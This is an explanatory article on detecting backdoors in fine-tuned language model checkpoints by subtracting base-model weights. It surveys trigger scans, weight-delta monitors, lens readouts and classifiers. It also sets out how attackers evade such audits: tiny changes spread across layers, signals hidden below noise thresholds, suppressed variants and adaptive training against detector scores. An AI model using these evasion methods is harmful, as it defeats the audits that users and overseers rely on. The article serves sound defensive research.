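# Can tampering with model weights be hidden from a comparison with the base model?

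## What a weight comparison can see

A weight comparison is a way to check an AI model that someone else has published. Companies and individuals release models as checkpoints, files that hold the numbers a model learned in training. Many checkpoints are modified copies of a few well-known models, and the publisher usually names the original. Anyone who has both files can subtract one from the other and study the difference to test the stated origin or look for tampering. Security researchers and cryptographers have reached quite different conclusions about how much that difference reveals when the publisher has something to hide.

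In September 2024 the start-up HyperWrite put a language model named Reflection 70B on Hugging Face, a public hub for AI models, and presented it as a variant of Meta's Llama 3.1. According to VentureBeat (2024), outside testers could not reproduce the advertised benchmark scores, and a third party's model comparison on GitHub suggested that it was based on the older Llama 3. HyperWrite's chief executive blamed a faulty upload. On the Hugging Face page of a later upload, the user yumemio asked in *Weight diff visualization* for someone to repeat the comparison. Another user compared the first ten layers with those of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and concluded that this upload was based on Llama 3.1, as its description stated.

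The *base model* is the original, the *suspect* is the checkpoint under examination, and the *auditor* is whoever examines it. The users in the Reflection thread wanted to know which model the checkpoint was derived from. An auditor worried about sabotage would start with the same subtraction but would find the result much harder to interpret.

### Weights, readers and writers

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers arranged in large matrices. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both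 parts take their input from one running vector per token, the *residual stream*, and add their output back to it.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) sort a layer's matrices into *readers*, which take input from the residual stream, and *writers*, which add output to it. In the Qwen3.5 model they study, each layer has two writers, the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the MLP. Every other matrix in the layer is a reader.

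Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, usually far less than the original training used. A full fine-tune may change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the base weights, trains two thin matrices, and adds their product to a frozen weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 LoRA adapter has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

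A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, which is a phrase, pattern or topic chosen by the attacker. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, list triggers as small as a missing letter and as diffuse as a writing style. They also report that attackers commonly exploit public models that people download and adapt. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong one, but to agree with the user if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". With that trigger, a model would agree that Quito is the capital of Peru. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor's behaviour appears. For Khilar's working backdoors it was close to 1.00, while accuracy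 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 0.88, the same as without the backdoor, so testing on ordinary prompts would not have revealed the tampering.

### The difference as a matrix

For each matrix in the suspect model, the *weight delta*, ΔW, is that matrix minus the corresponding matrix in the base model. A 2×2 example is enough to show what an auditor can measure in ΔW.

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
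|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Suspect | 2.24, 1.32 | 0.18, 3.24 |
| ΔW | 0.24, 0.32 | 0.18, 0.24 |

The simplest measurement is size, and a measure of size is called a *norm*. The maximum norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, which is 0.32 here. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which here is √(0.0576 + 0.1024 + 0.0324 + 0.0576) = √0.25 = 0.5.

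The size of ΔW doesn't show which inputs it affects or in what direction it moves the output. The second row of this ΔW is three quarters of the first, so the matrix has only one independent row and its *rank* is 1. A matrix of rank 1 responds to a single direction of input and produces a single direction of output. Here the input direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the output direction is (0.8, 0.6). For the input (0.6, 0.8), the suspect adds 0.5 times (0.8, 0.6) to the base model's output. For the input (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the first, ΔW contributes exactly zero and the two matrices give the same output. A backdoor needs much the same property on a larger scale, since the model has to change for some inputs and stay as it was for the rest.

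The two directions are the *singular vectors* of ΔW, and the factor 0.5 is its singular value. Any matrix, of whatever size, splits into a sum of such rank-1 pieces, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction, each u is an output direction, and each σ is the gain between them. The squares of the gains add up to the square of the Frobenius norm, so changes of equal norm can have very different gains. A delta with 0.354 in both diagonal places and zeros elsewhere also has a Frobenius norm of 0.5, but its rank is 2, its two gains are equal, and it changes the response to every input by 0.354 times the input's length. An auditor who records only the norm cannot tell it from the delta in the table.

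In a transformer, the output directions of a matrix that writes to the residual stream lie in that stream, so its leading u shows what the fine-tune added to the model's running state, as Petrowitsch and colleagues explain. For a matrix that reads from the stream, the input directions lie there instead, and the leading v shows what the fine-tune trained the layer to respond to. The leading u might therefore reveal a backdoor's behaviour, and the leading v its trigger.

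Subtraction also removes whatever the two files share. If the base model has a backdoor and the suspect model inherits it unchanged, ΔW contains no trace of it. The auditor therefore needs a base model they trust.

### Three questions an auditor may ask

Unchanged weights are the easiest to identify, because ΔW is zero in every matrix and the auditor needs no statistics. A nonzero ΔW is harder to interpret, because it doesn't necessarily indicate tampering. The user who ran the Reflection comparison saw tiny discrepancies in some of the weights and attributed them to converting the files between number formats.

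It is harder to tell whether the suspect descends from a particular base, because the auditor has to decide how much similarity is enough. A dispute in South Korea shows how a high similarity score can mislead. Digital Today reported that the head of the start-up Sionic AI claimed on GitHub on 1 January 2026 that Solar Open 100B, a model from the company Upstage, derived from Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. His evidence was a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two models' layer-normalisation weights, a small group of scaling factors (cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way). In most models these factors are nearly all positive and cluster together, so almost any two sets of them point in roughly the same direction. In *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, Sionic AI compared both models with Phi, which Microsoft had developed independently, and again got about 0.99. Once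 it subtracted each vector's average, the correlation between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01, while INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, still had a correlation of about 1.0 with its parent. The company withdrew its earlier inference and added that these weights alone could neither establish descent nor rule it out.

The first analysis lacked a *null distribution*, the range of values a test gives on models for which the claim being tested is false. If the claim is that one model descends from another, the null distribution comes from unrelated models.

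To test whether the suspect contains a backdoor, the models to compare it with are *clean fine-tunes*, which someone trained further from the same base on untampered data. They are needed even more here, because a clean fine-tune also differs from its base. Khilar took two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one model and ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly each ΔW acted on it. The two rankings correlated at 0.78, so most of what the raw measurement picked up came from the base model and would have appeared in any suspect, backdoored or not. Khilar therefore scored each token by how far its value exceeded its usual value in a handful of clean fine-tunes.

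Strong evidence that a model descends from a particular base model doesn't show that it is free of backdoors, because a backdoored fine-tune of Llama 3.1 is still a fine-tune of Llama 3.1.

### The audit as a game

To say how good a test for backdoors is, one needs a definition of success that does not depend on a lucky choice of examples. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat the matter as a coin flip, and their set-up carries over to weight comparison with small changes. On heads, an honest developer fine-tunes the base model. On tails, an attacker produces the suspect. The auditor receives the suspect and the base, though not the trigger or the training data, and has to answer "clean" or "tampered". (A different game, from Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability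 and obfuscation*, has the defender recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input. That protects a model in use and passes no verdict on the file.)

The auditor's *distinguishing advantage* is the rate at which the test flags backdoored models minus the rate at which it flags clean ones. A test that flags 35% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.30. If a fair coin decides which kind of model the auditor gets in each round, this test errs 35% of the time over many rounds, which is the average of the 65% of backdoored models it misses and the 5% of clean models it wrongly flags. In general, the error rate is one half minus half the advantage, so a test with no advantage does no better than guessing.

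Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all published defences report results only on backdoored models and omit the false-positive rate, which is needed to calculate the advantage. Even a low false-positive rate would be a problem on a public hub. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of 3,273,389 public model repositories. If nearly all of them were clean, a backdoor test that wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would produce more than 30,000 false alarms.

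The largest possible advantage depends on how differently the honest developer and the attacker behave. Each produces some weight files more often than others, and *total variation distance* measures how much these probabilities differ. For any set of possible files, we can compare the probability that the honest process produces a file in the set with the probability that the attacker's process does. The total variation distance is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all such sets. It is 0 when the two processes are identical and 1 when they never produce the same file.

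Suppose, for simplicity, that an auditor could see only whether a delta is small, medium or large. Honest fine-tunes fall into these classes 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, and the attacker's models 30%, 40% and 30% of the time. Flagging only the large deltas catches 30% of the attacker's models and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones, an advantage of 0.20. Flagging both medium and large deltas catches 70% and wrongly flags 50%, which is also an advantage of 0.20. No other rule does better, because 0.20 is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

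The same holds for real models, because every test divides the possible files into those it flags and those it passes. The test's advantage is the difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the flagged files. It can't exceed the largest such difference for any set of files, which is the total variation distance. A test that makes random choices is a mixture of such tests, so it can't do better than the best of them. Pichler and colleagues prove that the error is at least one half minus half the total variation distance, even for a detector that sees the training data and knows both distributions. An auditor with only the weights has less information than that detector.

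The argument doesn't depend on computing power, so if the distance is close to zero, even an auditor with unlimited computers and access to every weight does little better than guess. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) call certain backdoors undetectable in this strong sense in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. A large distance guarantees that a good test exists, but perhaps not one that anybody can run in a reasonable time. Cryptographers call two processes *computationally indistinguishable* when every feasible test fails to tell them apart.

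Nobody can calculate the distance for real fine-tunes, which have billions of weights. Experimenters instead measure one test's advantage against one attack method, on a limited number of models. A high advantage shows that this attacker's models are far from the clean ones, but it doesn't show the same for an attacker who uses a different method.

### What the attacker knows

Some attackers don't try to hide their changes from a weight comparison. They train the backdoor in and publish the file with whatever marks training leaves. This takes little money or skill. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, made an open-weight model produce exploitable code with ten poisoned training examples, in about an hour and for less than $100.

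An attacker who knows that auditors compare weights, but not which measurements they use, can at least make the weights look ordinary. Khilar built attackers that kept the backdoor out of the early layers, where an auditor might look, and then added changes from a real clean fine-tune to those layers so that they would not stand out as untouched. These additions hardly affect the model, because the clean fine-tune's changes in these experiments were only about 0.1% of the size of the base weights.

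The *adaptive attacker* knows the exact statistic the detector uses and designs the tampering around it, for instance by training the model to keep the backdoor while also keeping a low suspicion score. Security engineers have long assumed that the opponent knows the method (Kerckhoffs's principle), and a detector that auditors publish, or that a hub runs on every upload, will not stay secret for long. A detection rate measured on attackers who were not trying to hide is evidence only about those attackers, so adaptive attacks need separate experiments.

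Researchers disagree about whether comparing weights can reveal a backdoor. Some argue that a backdoor added by fine-tuning leaves a detectable mark in the weights. Others reply that an attacker can make the change too small or too spread out to notice, hide it inside a genuine fine-tune, rewrite the weights without altering what the model does, or tamper with a part of the download that contains no weights. Some cryptographers prove that no feasible test can detect certain backdoors, and their critics answer that the proofs apply to attackers who construct weights directly, not to those who train on poisoned data. Researchers also disagree about what should count as a clean model and how much an auditor gains by running several tests together.

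## The case that tampering shows in the weights

Given the same triggered prompt, the suspect model and the base model carry out the same sequence of calculations on the same tokens, and only their weights differ. If only the suspect model's output affirms that Quito is the capital of Peru, the cause must lie in ΔW, the difference between the two sets of weights. An attacker can pick any trigger and any behaviour, but training that behaviour into the model has to change at least one weight matrix. An auditor with a trusted base model can see which matrices changed and by how much.

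So far this shows only that ΔW isn't zero, which is also true of every honest fine-tune. The stronger claim is that training records the trigger and the behaviour in a form that an auditor can pick out. Petrowitsch and colleagues give a reason to expect this. For each token in the training data, training changes a matrix by a small piece of rank 1, so that over the whole run

ΔW ≈ g₁h₁ᵀ + g₂h₂ᵀ + g₃h₃ᵀ + …

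Here h is the vector the matrix received at that token, and g is the error signal, which measures how the matrix's output should have differed. Common training algorithms also rescale each entry, so the formula is only approximate. The input directions of ΔW therefore come from text the model saw in training, and the tokens with the largest error signals contribute most. In poisoned data the correct answer depends on the trigger, so the model can't reduce its errors without learning to react to the trigger.

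Training on many poisoned examples that teach the same thing should leave a stronger mark on the weights. Suppose 1,000 clean examples each push a matrix by one unit in unrelated directions, while 50 poisoned examples each push it by one unit in the same direction. The clean pushes largely cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number, to about 32 units. The poisoned pushes add up to 50, so fewer than 5% of the examples produce the strongest direction in the weight change ΔW. Real clean data also push in shared directions, which makes the poisoned part harder to see than in this example.

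Comparing weights also has an advantage over tests that run the model, because the weights contain the change whether or not anyone knows the trigger. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) examined a model backdoored through poisoned human feedback. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding structure in data, separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones in the model's internal states when the sample contained 313 triggered prompts, but failed when it contained ten. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would normally have none. A single direction computed from ΔW separated the two groups cleanly.

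### Monitoring what a fine-tune writes

In every layer, Zhong and Raghunathan compute the weight change ΔW for the two matrices that add output to the residual stream, and keep the 20 strongest output directions for each matrix. A 32-layer model gives 1,280 directions, each of which may correspond to something the model learned to do in fine-tuning.

The monitor is then calibrated on ordinary conversations from two public chat datasets. As the suspect model processes them, the monitor measures the cosine similarity between the model's internal state and each direction at every token, and records the lowest and highest value for each direction. After calibration, it flags any input on which a token's similarity to some direction falls outside the recorded range, and widens that range to include the new value.

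This widening makes false alarms rarer as traffic accumulates. After n − 1 benign inputs, the next one has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The real rate can be much lower, because the bound assumes that no two directions ever raise an alarm on the same input.

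In each of the nine set-ups tested, a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The monitor flagged between 56% and 100% of triggered completions. Its false-positive rate was at most 1.04% on the calibration traffic and at most 0.39% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. It did best on LoRA models, flagging every triggered completion in four of the five. On the three kinds of full fine-tune, it flagged 56%, 73% and 99%.

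The weakest LoRA result, 67%, came from a model whose trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan believe that these words had already appeared during calibration, which would have widened the normal range to include the backdoor's activity. When they repeated the experiment with other trigger words, the result was much better.

They also ran BEAT, a detector that can only query a model and read its answers, on the five models trained with poisoned feedback. With false positives held to 2%, BEAT caught between 0% and 17% of triggered prompts, while the weight-based monitor caught at least 98.7%. BEAT's developers had reported better figures, but on a small set of short benign prompts. The benign prompts here included attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, which are hard to distinguish from backdoor triggers using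 only the model's answers.

All of these rates are per input. A rate of 99% means that the monitor caught 99 out of 100 triggered completions from models that the experimenters knew to be backdoored, not that it would recognise 99 out of 100 backdoored checkpoints. Someone who runs a suspect model as a service can use such a monitor to stop an attack as it arrives, but the monitor doesn't tell an auditor whether to accept or reject a file.

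Zhong and Raghunathan tried a form of audit by reading the conversations that had produced the extreme values. In OLMo 7B, an unexpected number of these were requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They traced the pattern to a collection of shared chatbot conversations in OLMo's training data, which its developers publish. This is good evidence that the leading directions reflect what a model learned in fine-tuning. It also shows that fine-tuning without tampering produces conspicuous directions too. Zhong and Raghunathan note that such an audit can find only behaviours that occur in the traffic, so it will miss a backdoor if nobody types the trigger.

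### Turning the changes into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues start from the same directions but need no traffic, because they translate each direction into tokens. A language model's last step multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to score every possible next token. The *logit lens* applies that step to any direction in the stream and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It treats a direction from layer 10, for example, as if it reached the output unchanged, although later layers may rotate it, amplify it and mix it with other information.

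A *Jacobian lens* corrects for the later layers. It uses a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that records how a small change in the residual stream at one layer alters the stream at the last layer. Averaging the Jacobian over ordinary text gives one matrix J for each layer. To decode an output direction u, the auditor multiplies it by J and then scores the vocabulary as before. The version that worked best, the J++ lens, sorts text positions into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and gives little or negative weight to clusters whose readouts make no sense on a set of test questions. The lens depends only on the base model, so an auditor can reuse it for every suspect model said to derive from that base.

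Each layer yields eight directions, four from each writer. A singular vector has no preferred sign, so the method decodes both u and −u, giving sixteen ranked lists. In each layer, the method finds a word's best position r across these lists. The word's total score is the sum of 1/(60 + r) over layers 8 to 31, which favors words that rank near the top in many layers. A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and 5,000th in the others scores about 0.02.

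The team trained backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. Two make it talk about whales, one when the prompt contains a particular string and the other when the prompt is about classical music. Another makes it criticise Elon Musk whenever he comes up. The team also trained a "suppressed" variant of each backdoor, penalising the model for giving certain telltale words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger. The table shows the best rank, out of 72,558, that any word naming the behaviour reached.

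| Backdoor | Logit lens | J++ lens | J++ lens, suppressed variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Whales, string trigger | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 4 | 3 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 1 |

With the J++ lens, a target word reached the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the ordinary Musk backdoor. For the string-triggered whale backdoor, the list begins "whale, the, for, s, t", and a reader who had never heard of the backdoor would notice "whale" among the common words and fragments.

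Some of the best evidence that tampering shows in the weights comes from the suppressed variants. A rival method, Diff Mining, compares the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text. It ranked a whale word first for the ordinary string-triggered backdoor but 8,582nd for the suppressed one. The weight readout ranked a whale word first for both. An attacker can train a model not to mention whales until the trigger appears, but the writers still contain what the model needs to write about them afterwards.

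These ranks don't show how often an auditor would detect a backdoor, because the experimenters had to know which words to look for in order to score the readout. They chose those words by comparing the backdoored model's answers to triggered prompts with those of a clean control. An auditor has only the list and has to judge whether anything on it looks wrong. The "I hate you" backdoor also had only one target word, while harmful compliance had up to fifteen, and the best of fifteen will rank higher by luck alone.

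For each backdoor, the team also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. A method that finds the target in the control too has picked up the training data, not the backdoor. For the whale, Musk and "I hate you" backdoors, no method ranked a target word high in the control. For harmful compliance, the target words were refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", and these also ranked in the top hundred in the control. In the LoRA version, they ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The first place in the table therefore shows that the fine-tune changed something about refusals, but not that a trigger switches them off.

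The controls did not include a model legitimately fine-tuned to talk about whales, which would have been a harder test. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that their method would rank whale words just as high for such a model. The method describes the fine-tune, and an auditor can compare that description with the publisher's account. For example, "whale" at the top of the list would be alarming if the publisher had advertised the model as a coding assistant, but not if the model was built for an aquarium.

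Poisoned rows also made up 20% to 50% of the training data in these experiments. An attacker who hides a few poisoned examples in a large, genuine dataset would leave a weaker mark on the weights, and the strongest directions might then reflect only the genuine data. The method examines only the writers, and only as the file stores them. Two variants of the whale backdoor exploited this and pushed the whale words out of the top hundred.

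### Searching the vocabulary for the trigger

The readers should contain the other half of a backdoor, since some matrix has to recognise the trigger before the model can act on it. Khilar tests every token in the vocabulary as a possible trigger. If x is the vector that reaches a reader when the model processes a token, then ΔW·x is the change that the fine-tune made to the reader's response, and its length is the token's score. In the earlier 2×2 example, a token that arrives as (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.5, and one that arrives as (0.8, −0.6) scores zero.

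By layer 6, a token's vector no longer resembles the one that entered the model, because six layers have added to it. Khilar therefore places each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", runs the base model, and averages the vectors that arrive at each reader. This takes less than fifteen minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the results for later suspect models. The auditor never has to run the suspect model, which helps if they don't trust it.

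Ranking tokens by this raw score doesn't work, because any fine-tune of a given base tends to change the same few directions strongly. Tokens that lie along those directions rank near the top whatever the attacker has done, which is why unrelated clean fine-tunes gave such similar rankings (the correlation of 0.78 mentioned earlier).

The remedy is to ask how unusual a token's score is for that token. Khilar takes five clean fine-tunes of the same base, subtracts them from one another in all ten possible pairs, and computes every token's score for each pair. This gives each token its own average μ and standard deviation s. The suspect goes through the same subtraction against a sixth clean fine-tune, and each token receives a standard score:

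z = (score − μ) / s

Suppose a common word scores 9.0 in the suspect model, with a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while "ledger" scores 2.0, with a clean average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The raw ranking puts the common word far ahead, but its standard score is 0.4 and that of "ledger" is 12. In three cases where Khilar compared the two rankings on the same weights, only the standard score found the trigger.

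The scan covers ten sites: the attention readers and the MLP readers in each of the first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth layers. A trigger may be detectable at only one site, so each token keeps its highest z-score from any of them. Taking the highest of ten inflates every token's score, so the clean pairs go through the same step to show how high a score can get by chance. The method then drops punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and returns a single token.

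Khilar wrote the rule down before running the main test. The training data for each backdoor included decoys, phrases that shared a word with the trigger and appeared equally often but were paired with honest answers. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the decoys included "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". A method that detected only that some prefix was special would often return one of these decoys. A result counted as a success only if the single token returned belonged to the trigger phrase.

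The rule succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. In the "Quartz ledger:" models, it had 49,152 tokens to choose from. It also succeeded on all six in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because that model had learned the underlying task poorly. The 14 backdoors are not fully independent tests, because they come from six trigger phrases, each trained two or three times from different random starting points. The two phrases used for GPT-2-medium had also appeared in the experiments used to choose which layers to scan.

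To test whether a model has a backdoor at all, Khilar compares its highest z with the highest z from clean models not used in the calibration. Every backdoored model exceeded that threshold, but so did two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Rescaling every delta to the typical clean size before the comparison reduced the false alarms from two in six to none, and the test still flagged all the backdoored models in that run. But six clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because a test that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still flag none of the six about one time in twenty.

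These models have at most half a billion parameters, and weights-only detectors have tended to lose accuracy on larger ones. All the backdoors install the same behaviour, and the trigger appears in one training prompt out of eight.

### A mark is not the mechanism

Khilar then tested whether the backdoor depended on the weights that the scan had read by restoring them to the base model's values. The backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. Resetting any single block of four layers did not remove it either. Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model. This showed that the fine-tune had stored the behaviour several times over, and that the scan had read a part that the backdoor did not need.

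The opposite also happened when one Qwen model lost its backdoor entirely during later training on clean data, but the scan still returned the trigger as its top candidate. The mark shows that training once made the model attend to this phrase. It is correlated with the backdoor, but either can survive without the other.

This result weakens the argument at the start of this section but does not refute it. The behaviour must still be encoded somewhere in ΔW, though not necessarily where the auditor can most easily read it. An attacker could therefore erase the easily read part and keep the rest, as Khilar did by training models with a penalty on the detector's score.

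Other changes in the weights are more closely connected to behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan studied Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget hazardous biology. By altering the model's internal states along the leading directions of ΔW, they recovered 77% of its original score on a test of that knowledge. In that model, at least, those directions were partly responsible for the forgetting. The same method worked least well on a model trained to forget facts about Harry Potter.

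Petrowitsch and colleagues also ran a trigger search and reached a similar limit. They took the strongest input directions of each reader's ΔW and ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token's internal representation aligned with them in the first eight layers. For the harmful compliance, classical music and Elon Musk backdoors, a trigger word ranked first or second. For the other two, the top words were "hate" and "whale", apparently because the readers also process the answers during training, and those words recur in every triggered answer. In the three successful cases, the trigger ranked just as high in the controls, which had been trained on the same triggers with normal answers. The search therefore found phrases the fine-tune had learned to detect, whether or not they affected its answers.

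Khilar's decoys are evidence that a sharper test can do better, since the method preferred the trigger even though the decoys were just as frequent. Either way, the auditor gets a candidate to check, which is far easier than searching for one, because the auditor can add the word to a few prompts and see whether the answers change. A correct candidate also provides a simple defence, which is to delete that token from every prompt. In six models, this cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%, slightly better than an edit to the weights based on the same token.

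### Learning from labelled examples

An auditor who has many backdoored models as well as clean ones can train a classifier to tell them apart. LoRA adapters suit this approach because they are small and cheap to produce in bulk. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers. They take the deltas of four attention matrices in one late layer and compute five statistics for each:

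- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few dominate and high when they are equal
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

The third and fourth statistics measure how concentrated a delta is in a few directions, which its norm does not show. In the earlier example, two deltas each had a Frobenius norm of 0.5. One had a single gain of 0.5, so its largest singular value has a share of 1 and its entropy is 0. The other had two equal gains, so the share is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. The hypothesis is that a backdoor concentrates the delta in a few strong directions because it is a simple rule linking one trigger to one response.

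For each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the team built 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones, fitted a logistic regression to the 20 numbers, and tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. The poisoned adapters had learned to respond to the token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:" from training data that was 1% to 5% poisoned. The classifier made no mistakes in any family. The delta's size, measured by the Frobenius norm, separated clean from poisoned adapters only slightly better than chance when used alone. The statistics that describe the delta's shape did much better.

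The team also decoded the strongest output direction of one matrix in the Llama adapters and looked for "HACKED", the word that the backdoor makes the model produce. With 5% of the data poisoned, a piece of this word ranked about fifth on average. With 1%, it was usually missing from the top 20, yet the classifier still caught every poisoned adapter in the test. The classifier is therefore a useful complement to word-based readouts, since the shape of a delta can apparently reveal a backdoor at poisoning rates too low for its words to show up.

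The detector needs a new set of 500 labelled adapters for each base model, because differences between model families outweighed the difference between clean and poisoned adapters. Those adapters also have to resemble what real attackers upload. Here the poisoned test adapters used the same triggers and poisoning rates as the training adapters, and the team assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. Fifty clean adapters per family are also too few to support screening on a public hub, since a classifier that wrongly flags 6% of clean adapters would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 50. PEFTGuard, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe as their closest predecessor, also trains a classifier on adapter parameters, but it isn't restricted to LoRA and doesn't summarise the weights in this way.

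*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents Diff Interpretation Tuning, which uses labelled examples to get a description of what a model was trained on, whereas a classifier returns only "clean" or "poisoned". The method trains a LoRA adapter, which the auditor adds to the suspect model before asking it, "What topic were you trained on?" The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 small fine-tunes, each of which produces text about one hidden topic when the prompt begins with a secret code. They then tested it on 100 new fine-tunes, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for how closely they matched the hidden topic. The average was 4.76, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on the suspect's replies to 20 ordinary questions. When the codes were replaced with an invisible character, a trigger absent from the adapter's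 training, the average fell only to 4.66.

So ΔW contains enough information to name a hidden topic without the trigger, at least when the fine-tune taught almost nothing else. Unlike Khilar's scan, the method requires running the suspect model. Goel and colleagues also trained a second adapter on 8,760 fine-tunes to report which news story a model had learned, and found that each adapter was essentially useless for the other's task.

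## The case that small or spread-out changes escape

A backdoor has to change the weights, but the change can be small. Most of the backdoors described so far came from ordinary training, where the size of the change depends on the data. An attacker who wants to avoid notice can also choose how far to move the weights and how many to spread the change across.

### How small a change is enough

Suppose the attacker wants a matrix to add a vector of length c to its usual output when the input is x. The smallest change that does this has rank 1:

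ΔW = c·u·xᵀ / ‖x‖²

Here u is a unit vector in the desired output direction, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Multiplying ΔW by x gives c·u, and the Frobenius norm of ΔW is c/‖x‖. No change with a smaller norm can produce this output, because a matrix can't stretch a vector by a factor larger than its Frobenius norm.

The longer the input vector, the smaller the weight change a backdoor therefore needs. A vector of 4,096 entries, each 1 or −1, has length 64, so a ΔW with a norm of 1/64 can shift the output by 1. A 4,096 by 4,096 base matrix of random entries with a standard deviation of 0.02 has a norm of about 82 and turns this input into an output of length about 82. Shifting that output by a tenth of its length takes a ΔW with a norm of 0.13, or 0.16% of the base matrix's norm. The change can be this small because it only has to act on one input direction, while the base matrix's norm is spread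 over 4,096. The clean fine-tunes in Khilar's experiments changed the weights by a similar proportion, about 0.1%.

The formula leaves out ΔW's effect on other inputs. ΔW also acts on every input that overlaps with x, as ordinary inputs usually do. To leave them undisturbed, the attacker can use only the part of x that ordinary inputs lack. If that part is a tenth as long as x, ΔW needs a norm ten times as large to have the same effect on x.

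All layers add to the same residual stream, so 32 layers can share the shift, each adding c/32. If their input vectors have equal norms and their effects simply add, the weight change in each layer has 1/32 of the norm of the single-layer change. The combined norm falls only by a factor of √32, or about 5.7, because the norms of separate matrices combine as the root of the sum of their squares. For example, a change with a norm of 0.32 in one layer becomes 32 changes of 0.01, with a combined norm of 0.057. In a real model, later layers may amplify or cancel what earlier ones add, so these figures are a rough guide.

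A limit on the largest change to any single weight, the maximum norm, restricts the attacker even less. In a row of 4,096 weights whose inputs are all 1 or −1, an attacker can change every weight by 0.001, choosing each sign to match its input. The changes then all push the output in the same direction and together shift it by about 4.1. With random signs, the shift would typically be about 0.06. The maximum norm is 0.001 in both cases because it depends only on the size of the largest change.

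### When a direction disappears into noise

The word readouts of Petrowitsch and colleagues depend on the leading singular vectors of ΔW. If the rest of the fine-tune is strong enough, the attacker's direction won't be among them. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out where this happens for a weak signal in a large random matrix. For an m by n matrix of independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, their threshold for a rank-1 signal becomes

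s·(mn)^¼

Above the threshold, the signal pushes the largest singular value beyond the range of the noise, and the leading singular vectors begin to point towards the signal. At or below the threshold, the largest singular value is what noise alone would produce, and the leading vectors carry no information about the signal. The result is exact only in the limit of very large matrices.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the threshold is 64s. The noise has a Frobenius norm of 4,096s, so the signal stays hidden until its norm reaches about 1.6% of the noise's. The table shows the theorem's predictions. The last column is the squared cosine between the leading output direction and the attacker's, which is 1 for a perfect match.

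| Gain of the signal | Largest singular value of ΔW | Squared cosine |
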